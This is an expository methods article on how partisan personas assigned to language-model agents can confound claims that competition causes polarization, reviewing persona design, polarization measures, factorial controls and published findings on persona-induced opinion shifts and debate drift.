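# Partisan personas as a confound in studies of polarization among AI agents

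## What a partisan persona is and how its effect can pass for an effect of competition

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Social scientists and computer scientists use these models to stand in for people in simulated elections, debates and social networks. Some of them study polarization, in which the simulated people move towards the ends of the political scale or two camps move apart. Some experiments test whether competition, for votes or likes for example, causes polarization. Often, though, the experimenter has given each simulated person a partisan persona before the competition starts, in a few lines that assign a political identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat." The persona can shift the model's answers even without competition, so readers may attribute to competition an effect that the persona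 caused.

### The parts of an agent

In this literature, an agent is a language model together with the text that the experimenter's software sends to it. The base model is typically an off-the-shelf one, such as GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in most designs it doesn't change during the experiment. The software puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before all other text. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain that at each turn the software combines the persona, the agent's memory of earlier rounds, the task, and any messages from other agents. The model samples a reply to the combined text, and that reply can become part of what other agents read next.

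In older simulations of opinion change, each agent's opinion was a number updated by a formula. A language-model agent has only text in place of that number. The software resends the agent's persona word for word at every turn, so later events don't erase it as they can erase the effect of a starting position.

A persona is the text in the prompt that tells the agent who to be, for instance a party member, a survey respondent or a candidate. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, build theirs from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US voters. Their software turns each respondent's answers into sentences addressed to the model. This is one of their examples, shortened:

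| What the survey recorded | What goes into the persona |
|---|---|
| Age and state | "Age: 32." "You are from California." |
| Vote | "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020." |
| Party | "You are a strong Democrat." |
| Ratings of 90 and above, or 10 and below, on a 0–100 scale of warmth | Things the agent loves (Democrats and journalists among them) and hates (Donald Trump, the NRA) |
| Ideology | "You consider yourself slightly liberal." |
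| Interests | Wine tasting, art galleries, podcasts |

The respondent behind this persona is only slightly liberal, yet the agent also gets a party, a vote, and lists of what it loves and hates. People who take surveys give a position on every question, but their answers seldom show how much they care. Michailidis and colleagues suspect that a model treats each sentence built from these answers as an instruction to act on. Their agents also have a public biography of at most 140 characters, which other agents can see, while the persona stays private.

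Other studies describe the persona in far fewer words. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of conversations between people and GPT-4.1, uses a single sentence to assign the model the values typical of one party. The prompts in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) name no party. They describe the agent as "a social media user" and give it a topic and a current view on that topic. After each post it reads, the model picks the description that best fits its view at that point.

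That last agent has an opinion but no partisan persona, because a persona is partisan only if it states or clearly implies a party, an ideology or a vote. The persona in the table would still be partisan without "You are a strong Democrat," because it also includes a vote and an ideology. A neutral persona, such as "You are an American," gives the agent an identity but states no politics. In a persona-free arm (experimental condition), the agents get the task but no identity.

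### What counts as competition

Competition means that an agent's reward depends on doing better than a rival. Two agents who argue opposite sides of the abortion question are not competing unless their rewards depend on who wins. The review *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) covers competitions that researchers have set up as auctions, simulated markets and the party game Werewolf. Researchers usually introduce competition to an agent in one of three ways, and the choice among them matters more here than the setting does.

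The simplest way to make agents compete is to instruct them to win. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tells debating agents that "There is only one winner" and that the loser will be removed from the platform, then compares them with agents in an ordinary debate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) changes even less. Four participants receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put in a shared pot. One version of the prompt calls them teammates working together, and the other calls them players competing. In a design like this, the rivalry lies in the wording, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether the agents are responding to incentives or to the word "competing".

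An experimenter can also give the agents feedback on how they are doing. In *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early example, restaurant agents compete for customers in a virtual town and change their operating strategies as they compete. Ma and colleagues add a judge who sends comments to every debater after each round, or have the debaters vote on the worst proposal and announce the result. This feedback affects an agent through its memory and leaves the base model unchanged, so a new agent with an empty memory starts over.

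Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself. The experimenter collects winning messages and trains the model to produce more like them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with campaign messages that simulated voters preferred. The effects of this training remain even after the model's memory is cleared.

### Three meanings of "more polarized"

Suppose that every few rounds the experimenter privately asks each agent for its position on a scale from −3 to +3, as in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026). Asking privately separates an agent's position from its willingness to post about it. Extremity is a position's distance from the midpoint, so agents at −2 and +2 are equally extreme. The group gap is the difference between the average positions of two groups. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measures partisan polarization as the gap between Democrats and Republicans,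 and reports it separately from the overall spread of opinions.

Extremity can increase while the gap between the groups stays the same. Suppose every Democratic agent starts at −1 and every Republican agent at +1, and then all of them move two points to the right. The Democrats are now at +1 and the Republicans at +3. The gap is still 2, but average extremity, measured as distance from zero, has doubled from 1 to 2. Whether a paper reports a rise in polarization can therefore depend on which of the two it measures.

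Affective polarization concerns feelings. To measure it, Michailidis and colleagues have each agent rate both parties from 0 to 100. The score is the agent's rating of its own party minus its rating of the other. An agent with moderate views on taxes can still rate the other party at 5.

Two of these measures are hard to apply to agents without a persona. Extremity can be measured in every arm, because these agents still have positions. But they have no party of their own, so the subtraction that gives affective polarization can't be done, and there are no Democratic and Republican groups to average. The experimenter can group them another way, such as by the side they argue, but has to justify that choice.

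### Four cells, and the comparison that skips two of them

With persona present or absent and competition present or absent, there are four kinds of agent to look at.

| | Nothing to win | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Plain assistants do the task | Plain assistants compete |
| Partisan persona | Partisans do the task | Partisans compete |

Ma and colleagues provide examples for every cell in the top row, because their debaters have names like "Agent A" and no background. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) provides examples for the bottom row. Its Republican, Democrat and Neutral agents debate topics such as abortion and gun violence, and its charts track the agents' attitudes rather than who won.

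Reading across a row gives the competition effect, the change that competition causes when the persona stays fixed. Reading down the left-hand column gives the role-play effect, the change that the persona causes when there is nothing to win. Reading diagonally, from plain assistants to partisan competitors, mixes the two effects because both the persona and the competition have changed.

Comparing plain assistants that don't compete with partisan agents that do can't show whether the persona or the competition caused a difference. Suppose, hypothetically, that the plain assistants average 0.4 points from the midpoint and the partisan competitors average 1.9. The persona could account for the whole increase, in which case partisans would also average 1.9 without competing. If competition accounts for it instead, plain assistants would reach 1.9 once they had to compete. It's also possible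 that both untested groups would average 0.4, and that the increase appears only when the persona and competition are combined. Researchers call this last pattern an interaction effect, which means that competition moves agents with the persona by a different amount than agents without it.

Partisan personas may account for much of the polarization attributed to competition. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports markedly more polarized endorsements from models with partisan personas than from models with a neutral one, even though no rival was involved. It is also reasonable to expect a study to test every combination of conditions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studies the tendency of models to agree with their users, tests all eight combinations of three factors: whether the user reveals an identity,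 whether the user states an opinion, and whether the model has a persona.

Even with a complete table, the effect of a partisan persona may differ depending on how the persona is written, since the term covers both a single sentence and a page of survey answers. *Compared to What* (2026) makes the general point that when an experiment changes one variable in a prompt, and different wordings of that variable give different results, "the effect of the variable" does not refer to a single quantity. An experimenter can use one wording and limit the claim to it, or try several and see whether the result holds.

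### Four problems that share a name

People tend to call any trouble with personas "confounding". At least four different things can go wrong, and they need different repairs.

A partisan persona is a confound when it differs between the arms of a study along with competition. An experimenter might find that Democratic and Republican candidate agents in a mock election give more extreme answers than an ordinary assistant, and conclude that campaigning radicalizes, when the personas could also explain the difference. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the same fault in a cultural psychology study that prompted simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and simulated Americans in English, so any difference between them could come from culture or language. It proposes crossing the two, so that each identity appears in each language.

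If both arms of an experiment use the same partisan agents and only one arm offers a prize, the persona can't explain the difference between them, so the comparison isn't confounded. In their checklist for simulations, Michailidis and colleagues recommend this approach of varying the component you want to draw conclusions about while holding the personas fixed. The design is fine for claims about simulated partisans, but the result may not extend to other agents. For example, a study may find that partisan agents grow more extreme when votes are at stake and conclude that competition radicalizes AI agents, even though no agent without a party competed. An agent with the line "You are a strong Democrat" in its prompt might respond to a contest by sounding more like a Democrat, whereas an assistant without a persona might just write a clearer answer.

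Some experiments have no control arm at all. Partisan agents debate for ten rounds with a prize for the winner, end up further apart than they began, and the prize gets the credit, though they might have drifted just as far by talking. Chen and colleagues, who study stubborn extremists rather than competition, show both ways of counting. In their three opinion scenarios they measure drift from the population's state before the agents interact. For a repeated game they have the same population play five rounds without extremists and compare round by round. The latter comparison separates what the extremists did from what the population does anyway. (One of the opinion scenarios also includes a run with no extremists, so the material for such a comparison exists there too.)

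The competitive task can itself imply a party. This is the hardest of the four to notice because the prompt may contain no obvious partisan cue. An experimenter could delete every persona, tell the agent "you are running for Congress", and still get a speech that readers would identify as Republican or Democratic. El and Zou's campaign prompt names no party, but a candidate biography that accompanies it may name one.

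Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, explain why this happens. They varied the price of 40 supermarket products in a prompt and had a model fill in other details of the scene. When the current price went up, the model also raised the price the simulated customer had paid last time and the price of the competing product. That pattern makes sense in a shop, where expensive products tend to have expensive competitors, but it ruins an experiment meant to change only the current price. The simulated demand curve was an upside-down U, whereas human respondents bought less as the price rose. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) raises the same worry about a simulated hiring manager, who may infer a going wage from what the applicants ask for, and adds that human subjects may fill in gaps like this too.

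If the example is a congressional race instead of a price, the missing detail is the candidate's party. If the model fills in a party only in the competitive arm, the task has reintroduced the persona, and the supposedly persona-free comparison is confounded. Writing "you belong to no party" into the prompt may not fix this. Gui and Toubia warn that a detail the experimenter spells out becomes artificially prominent in the model's answer, and here that detail would be party itself. It seems safer to check first with their method, by giving the model the task exactly as the competing agents will see it, with a blank for the candidate's party, and counting its answers.

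## Measuring what the persona does to one agent alone

An experimenter can measure much of the role-play effect before any two agents interact. The experimenter asks each agent the outcome questions with the partisan persona in the prompt, then without it, and records how much the answers change.

### Asking the questions

Each question should go to the model in its own call, with only the persona, the question and the answer options in the prompt. If twenty questions were asked in one conversation, the prompt for the last would include nineteen earlier answers, and the model may simply stay consistent with them.

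Because the model samples its reply, the experimenter asks each question several times. The repeats add less information at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) ran 50 copies of each of 24 personas at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to the minimum. Every copy labelled the same photographs, and for the typical persona and photograph 98% of the copies chose the same label, so the 50 answers carried little more information than one. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, ran their simulated societies at 0.7. It makes sense to question lone agents at the temperature the contest will use, and to count personas rather than calls when calculating statistical significance.

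Wording can matter as much as the persona does. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire of 62 statements. It places respondents on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. Shuffling the answer options moved the average position of Llama-3.1-70B by 0.09 points, and paraphrasing the prompt moved it by 0.73. The same changes moved the much smaller Mistral-7B by 1.23 and 1.57 points. On that model, a persona effect of one point would be hard to distinguish from the effect of rephrasing. Studies should therefore run the agent with and without the persona under every wording, and compare the two within each wording. About half of the statements should lean left and half right, since a model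 that agrees with almost anything will otherwise look partisan.

Researchers also need to count missing answers. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, put the questions from four published political experiments to ten models without a persona. They excluded a model from an analysis if more than 10% of the expected answers in any condition were missing, which ruled out Claude 4.5 Haiku in all four. A partisan persona might make a model more likely to answer. The arm with personas would then include answers to sensitive questions that were missing from the other arm, and the two averages would not be comparable.

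Finally, the agent should answer some of the questions in its own words, for example in a short post. A rater who can't see the persona then places each of these answers on the same scale as the multiple-choice answers. Multiple choice makes the model pick a side where it might otherwise have hedged, so the two formats can give different results, and sometimes the difference is large.

### From answers to numbers

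Let $y_{ikr}$ be the answer that agent $i$ gives to question $k$ on the $r$-th asking, and let $m$ be the midpoint of the scale. Set $s_k=+1$ if a higher answer is further right and $s_k=-1$ if it is further left. With $K$ questions and $R$ repeats, the agent's signed position is

$$x_i=\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}s_k\,(y_{ikr}-m).$$

Negative values are on the left. The extremity of one agent is $|x_i|$, and for $N$ agents the average extremity is

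$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i|.$$

For two groups $A$ and $B$ with average positions $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$, the group gap is

$$G=\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A.$$

Dispersion, the overall spread of positions around their common average $\bar{x}$, is the standard deviation

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Extremity can mislead in two ways. An agent far to the left on guns and equally far to the right on trade has a signed position of zero, so it counts as a perfect moderate. If that seems wrong for the study, the experimenter can measure the distance from the midpoint on each question and then average the distances. Noise can also inflate extremity. An agent whose answers vary randomly around the midpoint will usually average slightly to one side of it, and the absolute value makes a deviation in either direction positive. Fewer repeats leave more noise in the average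 and so raise apparent extremity, which is a good reason to use the same $R$ in every arm.

Dispersion and the group gap are not independent. If the two groups are the same size and $W$ is the spread within them, then

$$S^2=W^2+\left(\frac{G}{2}\right)^2.$$

Two camps that move apart therefore raise the dispersion of the whole population, even if everyone inside each camp gives identical answers.

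### Measures that rise because someone assigned partisans

In a hypothetical population of 100 agents, every agent answers 0 without a persona. When the experimenter assigns a Democratic persona to 50 of them and a Republican persona to the other 50, the Democrats answer −2 and the Republicans answer +2.

| Measure | Without personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed position | 0 | 0 |
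| Extremity | 0 | 2 |
| Group gap (same two halves) | 0 | 4 |
| Dispersion | 0 | 2 |
| Dispersion within each party | 0 | 0 |

Extremity, gap and dispersion have all risen before any agent has read a message from another. The gap must widen if the agents follow the prompt and nothing within the groups offsets the effect. Extremity usually rises too, but it can fall. For example, a model that answers −2 by default and +1 when told to be a moderate Republican has moved three points but ended up closer to the middle.

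The problem is worst when the persona already contains the answer. Michailidis and colleagues include warmth ratings in their personas, so an agent asked how warmly it feels towards each party comes close to repeating its prompt.

Chen and colleagues told their planted extremists which numbers to give, always 1 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Their polarization rate is the share of all 104 agents, including the planted ones, who answer 1, 2, 6 or 7. In a hypothetical run with 20 planted agents, the rate would be at least 20/104, or 19%, before any other agent changed its answer.

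In the actual election run they planted five agents, and they publish the rate both ways. Leaving the extremists out lowers it from 77.2% to 76.1% with GPT-5.5 as the base model. The largest drop is with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 41.8% to 38.9%. So the flaw in the measure did little harm here. They also split the population's average drift towards the extremists' position into two parts:

$$\Delta=(1-\rho)\,\Delta_n+\rho\,\sigma\,(x_e-\bar{x}^{\text{ref}}).$$

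Here $\rho$ is the share of extremists, $\Delta_n$ is the drift of everyone else, $x_e$ is the extremists' fixed answer, $\bar{x}^{\text{ref}}$ is the population's average at the start, and $\sigma$ is +1 or −1 depending on which end the extremists occupy. The last term is positive even if nobody changes their mind. In a simulated financial crisis, it grew from 0.03 with one extremist to 0.33 with ten. The other agents moved slightly less with ten extremists (2.76 instead of 2.79), so the rise in total drift from 2.80 to 2.83 does not show that adding extremists made the others move more.

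The rate also needs a starting value. One of the six election questions asks how willing the agent is to share unverified claims of a rigged vote, and the average answer before any extremist spoke was 1.85. Answers are whole numbers from 1 to 7, so more than half of the agents must have answered 1 or 2. These agents already counted as polarized because they were unwilling to share such claims.

This experiment needed more than one measure. With GPT-5.5, 77% of agents finished near an end of the scale, and the gap between extremists and everyone else was 1.38. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 42% finished near an end, but the gap was 3.36. The gap was smaller in the more polarized GPT-5.5 society because most of its members had joined the extremists.

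### How far a label moves a model

The largest body of evidence on lone agents comes from two rounds of work with the Political Compass Test. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) had four small models take the test as each of 200,000 people, using short synthetic descriptions. They then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and ran the test again. The second round, in 2025, repeated this with seven models, three of them roughly ten times larger, and collected more than 260 million answers. The table gives the average shifts the labels produced in five of the seven models. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

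| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |

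The right-authoritarian label moved Llama-3.1-70B by more than a third of the width of the social axis. The left-libertarian label moved it about a quarter as far, probably because the models' answers were already in the left-libertarian corner for most of the unlabelled descriptions and had less room to shift.

Because of this asymmetry, assigning the two parties evenly does not cancel their effects. If half of a Llama-3.1-70B population got one party label and half got the other, the population's average would move about 1.8 points to the right on the economic axis. An experimenter who compared unlabelled agents before a contest with labelled agents after it could easily attribute that shift to competition.

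Qwen2.5-7B moved right on economics under the left-libertarian label, and by more than it did under the right-authoritarian label. Agents told to be on the left would have been 1.24 points to the right of agents told to be on the right. Three of the four small models moved right on economics under the left-wing label. An experimenter who skipped the solo questionnaire would not notice this and would label the groups by their assigned personas.

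Larger models generally moved further than smaller ones of the same family, though the two Llamas hardly differed on the economic axis. Bernardelle and colleagues caution against generalizing from this, since models of different sizes may also have been trained differently after the initial stage. Across all 200,000 descriptions without a label, the large models' answers also covered more of the compass (37–49%) than the small models' answers (14–35%). Personas with a business theme drifted right and those with a history theme drifted left, so an occupation can itself imply a political leaning.

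The direction of the right-authoritarian effect looks solid, since every model moved as intended in both rounds, but the exact sizes don't carry over reliably from one study to another. In the 2024 study the left-libertarian label moved Mistral-7B 2.18 points to the left on economics, and in the 2025 study it moved the same release 0.68 points to the right. The later study cleaned up the descriptions, but it's not clear that this explains the change of sign. The shifts also measure only what a label adds to an agent that already has a persona, not the full difference between a partisan agent and one with no persona. The models date from 2023 and 2024. A small trial with the more recent GPT-5.1 found a shift in the same direction, but the researchers don't treat it as evidence about commercial models in general. Someone planning an experiment should assume that the effect can be large and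 measure its size again with their own prompt and model.

### The same persona in free text

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, compared agents with the real people they were imitating. They chose 1,186 users of X who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election, and had six models reply to the same posts these users had answered. In one condition, the model got only a number for the user's political leaning, with a note on how to interpret it. In the other, it got the user's username, biography and 30 of their posts, but no stated leaning. A classifier labeled each reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

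Giving the agent only a political leaning had surprisingly little effect. DeepSeek, imitating Republicans, produced pro-Republican replies about 45% of the time. Adding the biography and posts raised the figure to 95%. The share of neutral replies written for neutral users fell from 71% to 13%, so the richer persona made agents partisan even when the users they imitated were not. For both parties, agents with the richer persona generally kept closer to the party line than the real users did. They also overused partisan symbols. DeepSeek put a rainbow emoji in its replies nearly 20 times as often as the humans did, and some campaign hashtags appeared 10 to 15 times as often. The researchers call this generative exaggeration.

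Differences in measurement may partly explain why a stated leaning had a weak effect on written replies but the shifts on the compass were huge. The classifier counted a reply as neutral unless it explicitly supported a party or its candidates, and the prompt asked for no more than 100 characters. A thoroughly Republican agent could therefore write a short complaint about border policy that counted as neutral. On the compass test, however, every answer is some degree of agreement or disagreement. A persona that has a weak effect in free text may still produce a wide gap on a questionnaire, and an experimenter whose contest consists of written posts needs to know both figures.

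The comparison with real users also shows whether an agent is more extreme than the people it imitates, which a persona-free arm can't show. If real Republicans on X are far from the midpoint, an agent that imitates one should be too, and only the distance beyond the human level is exaggeration. Researchers who study AI agents for their own sake can ignore this distinction, but it matters when agents are used to predict how people behave.

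### Questions on which politics hardly matters

By contrast, da Silva and colleagues found almost no effect of political orientation. They showed 50 photographs of city scenes to Qwen3-VL, a small model that reads both images and text, and asked it to rate each scene as negative, slightly negative, neutral, slightly positive or positive. Their 24 personas combined gender, income, politics and personality. On a scale from −2 to +2, conservative agents averaged −0.23 and progressive agents −0.13. This difference is statistically significant with nearly 60,000 answers, but the effect size is close to zero (r = 0.025). The difference between low and high income was almost three times as large.

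The personas seem to have made the labels more extreme, while leaving almost no gap between the political groups. With a persona, 77.8% of the labels were plain "negative" or "positive", compared with 65–66% without one and 35.3% among the human annotators. It would be rash to attribute this to politics, because every persona also had a gender, an income and a personality. The comparison arm isn't quite free of identity either, since its prompt begins "You are an impartial image annotator" and asks for objectivity, which could by itself steer a model away from the strongest labels. The arm without personas matched the human labels at least as well on every version of the task, and clearly better on the five-label one, so the personas did not make the labels more realistic in this setting.

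*Analyzing Persona Effects in Generated Explanations from Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) followed up by looking beyond the labels to what a similar set of agents wrote. It found that neutral captions of the scenes were similar across personas, but the sentences justifying a rating varied with the persona's political and socioeconomic attributes, a difference that the ratings alone would not have shown.

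The simplest reconciliation with the compass results is that parties disagree about taxes and policing and have no quarrel over whether a street looks pleasant. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* shows the same contrast inside one experiment. Six small models rated how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 to 5, as a typical, a left-leaning or a right-leaning social media user. On tweets that used persuasion techniques such as name-calling or appeals to fear, the left-leaning persona averaged 2.41 and the right-leaning one 3.43. On the remaining tweets the averages were 3.36 and 3.43, so a gap of a whole point had shrunk to less than a tenth. (These scores measure willingness to endorse, whichever side a tweet is on, so they aren't political positions in the sense of the formula for $x_i$.)

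The neutral persona averaged 2.10 on the persuasive tweets, further from the midpoint of 3 than either partisan average. The partisan personas created a wide gap between their two averages and moved both closer to the midpoint, the reverse of what happened with the photographs.

For these reasons, the solo questions should cover the same subject as the later contest. If the agents will compete over gun control, a questionnaire about street scenes will make the persona look harmless, and a general ideology test may exaggerate its effect.

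### What a changed answer means

Compass-style tests have weaknesses, most of which Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge. The test offers four answers and no middle one, so an agent with no view still has to take a side. It reduces politics to two numbers, within a Western and English-language frame. Its statements are also widely available online, so a model may have seen them in training along with typical answers. That problem seems especially serious for the two labels, which name opposite corners of the test's diagram. A model could have learned how a "right-authoritarian" scores on this questionnaire, in which case its score would be weak evidence of how it would argue as one.

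The persona changes the text that the model produces for a particular character. If the experimenter deletes it, the model returns to its old answers on the next call. Even a perfect test therefore wouldn't show that the persona had changed the model's convictions, supposing it has any. For someone checking a claim about competition, it hardly matters whether the model was expressing a view or playing a part.

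It is harder to tell whether the persona changes only an agent's answers or also how it handles new information. People often judge a policy by which party backs it, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. Dash and colleagues (2025) had studied this in models with assigned traits such as a political affiliation. Pate and colleagues left the traits out and repeated four human experiments to see whether party cues and similar prompts would affect a plain model as they affect people. Mostly they didn't. The best match with the human pattern was a correlation of 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on one of the four studies, and most were far weaker. So if partisan agents in a contest start to dismiss the other side's arguments because of their source, the persona is a more likely cause than a partisan habit the model would have shown anyway.

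A small effect in a lone agent doesn't rule out the persona as a confound, either. An agent might give mild answers to a questionnaire but bring up its party as soon as an opponent attacks it, and separate calls can't detect that.

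## Running the agents together with nothing to win

In the next arm of the experiment, agents with partisan personas interact in one conversation or network, with no reward, ranking or winner. A contest gives agents both contact with each other and something to win, so this arm separates the effect of contact from the effect of the stakes.

The easiest way to build this arm is to take the competitive version and remove the instruction to win, along with any vote counts, likes or judge's comments. The personas, base model, speaking order, number of rounds and memory stay the same. An instruction to persuade offers no reward, so it isn't competition in the sense used here, but an agent that argues to persuade may sound much like one that argues to win. Such an instruction should therefore appear in both arms or in neither. The word "debate" may matter less. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues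 (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, tried "conversation" instead and saw no significant difference.

### The gap at the start and the change since

Let $G_0$ be the group gap before the agents interact and $G_t$ the gap after $t$ rounds. Then

$$G_t=G_0+(G_t-G_0).$$

The first term is the gap that the personas created before anyone spoke, and the term in brackets is the change since.

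In a hypothetical experiment, Republican agents start at 85 and Democratic agents at 15 on a 0–100 scale of opposition to stricter gun laws, a gap of 70. After ten rounds of talk they stand at 78 and 23, a gap of 55. The gap has shrunk by 15 points, though the agents are still far enough apart that anyone who saw only the final figure would call them polarized. Suppose the same agents also go through a competitive version of the experiment.

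| | Gap at the start | Gap after ten rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 70 | 55 | −15 |
| Competition | 70 | 65 | −5 |

Competition left the agents 10 points further apart than they were in the talk-only arm. The gap still shrank within the competitive arm, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that competition made the agents more moderate, but only the comparison with the talk-only arm measures the effect of competition.

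### Drift towards the model's default

Taubenfeld and colleagues ran debates with nothing to win on three models from 2023, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B. They had the model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including each character's position on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debater was given only the line "You are an American", and the researchers treated its answers as the model's default. They ran each set-up 40 times. Before the debate and after every round, each agent privately rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10. No agent could see any earlier ratings, including its own.

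The default agent hardly moved, and the partisans drifted towards it. Most of the drift came in the first round, and little came after the third. On every topic except illegal immigration, the default was closer to the Democrats, so the Republicans moved more. Where the default leaned neither way, both sides moved towards the middle. The partisans' average ratings never crossed the default's, so the gap shrank without closing. The partisans drifted the same way when the default agent was absent, so its arguments can't be the whole cause.

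The best evidence that the base model is responsible comes from fine-tuning it. The researchers trained Mistral on 2,000 answers written in the voice of a Republican agent, then reran the debates with the original personas. The agents' ratings shifted in the Republican direction on all four topics. On racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to 1.9 in the version with the most trained parameters. Because the personas had not changed, the shift must have come from the model.

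This result is a reason for caution when comparing studies that use different base models. If the same two personas converge quickly on one base model and slowly on another, a contest run on the second will look more polarizing than one run on the first, even if the prize has no effect.

### How much of the drift needs other agents

A change in an agent's position during a conversation may not be caused by the other agents, since repeatedly answering the same question and writing several paragraphs on the subject between answers could also change it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* with six recent models, using GPT-6-sol for their main results. They followed Taubenfeld and colleagues' protocol but put six agents in each conversation, three on each side of a policy question, for three rounds. Most of their personas were ordinary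 Korean citizens with a life story, so the results apply more to contact in general than to partisans.

Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. The researchers then reran the rooms as sealed monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the rooms ended with almost the same average split as in the debates. In another control, agents answered the survey again without speaking. 16% of the answers changed (5–30% depending on the model), but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Much of the movement in the debates therefore didn't require an opponent, and writing about the issue seems to have been enough.

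If $M_t$ is the gap after $t$ rounds of sealed monologue, the change since the start splits again:

$$G_t-G_0=(M_t-G_0)+(G_t-M_t).$$

Suppose the agents in the gun-law example had ended at 58 after talking only to themselves. Then 12 of the 15 points would have disappeared without any agent hearing the other side, and contact would account for the other 3.

A second experiment by Jang and colleagues gives real figures for this split, with personas that did include a party. They built 498 agents per model from the records of people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The human panel barely moved during its final session, from 59.3% to 59.2% in favour of resuming. The GPT-6-luna agents fell from 63.3% to 45.0% in debate and from 63.3% to 47.6% in monologue, so nearly 16 of the 18 points went without any contact. (These are shares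 of the whole panel rather than gaps between parties, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The small role of peers may not carry over to American partisans. In the first experiment, other agents had a small effect, about a third of an agent per room, mostly on the one question that divided the personas, which was whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary effort. For a Republican and a Democrat, gun control is presumably more like that question than like the others, on which the personas largely agreed.

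Jang and colleagues also started GPT-6-sol rooms with everyone on one side, evenly split, or with everyone on the other side. On six of seven questions, the three kinds of room ended close together. This is the closest thing to a 2026 replication of the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, and it supports the idea that agents' final positions depend little on their opening ones. But the rooms ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey, which could be the opposite of the side the model chose without a persona. This complicates the idea that agents settle at the plain model's default. When asked whether climate policy should put adaptation before the energy transition, 97% of the personas chose adaptation, compared with 1% of answers given without a persona. An experimenter who predicted the drift from persona-free answers could therefore get even its direction wrong.

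Movement fell sharply in every model when the software restated each agent's starting position in a single line. A partisan persona that includes a view on the topic gives the agent a similar reminder at every turn, so it may also limit movement. Taubenfeld and colleagues' agents had such views in their life stories and drifted anyway. The measures may explain some of this, since a Republican who moves from 3 to 4 on a ten-point scale has drifted but hasn't changed sides. Newer models may also follow their instructions more closely, but nobody seems to have compared the two versions on one model.

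### Like-minded agents

Two parties can also move apart without meeting, if each becomes more extreme while talking to its own side. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who talked in one-sided groups became more extreme, with average extremity rising from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 3. The average hardly changed in two-sided groups, going from 1.92 to 1.96.

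Taubenfeld and colleagues found no such hardening among agents. When they put two Republicans together, their ratings became more moderate, with or without the default agent. Democrats also drifted towards the default.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* revisited the question in 2025 with Llama 3.2. Two agents of the same party, alone together, again showed no hardening. Their views hardened only when a Neutral agent joined them, and then in three of the eight combinations of party and topic: illegal immigration for Republicans, and gun violence and abortion for Democrats. The paper's summary presents the result as contrary to Taubenfeld's, but the disagreement is limited to those three cases. In the ordinary three-way debates, the Republicans again moved towards the Neutral agent while the others largely stayed where they were.

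Several differences in design could explain why adding a Neutral led to hardening in one study and not the other. I think the instructions are the most likely explanation, because the 2025 prompts told the partisans to influence the Neutral.

The Neutral gave them an audience to win over, which two Republicans alone didn't have. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave no such instruction. The measures also differ. In 2025 a second model, Mistral 7B, scored each speech from 1 to 7, whereas the earlier agents rated themselves in private. A speech can become fiercer while the private rating stays the same. The 2025 debates were also about specific proposals, such as a ban on one kind of abortion, while the earlier ones were about how serious a broad problem was.

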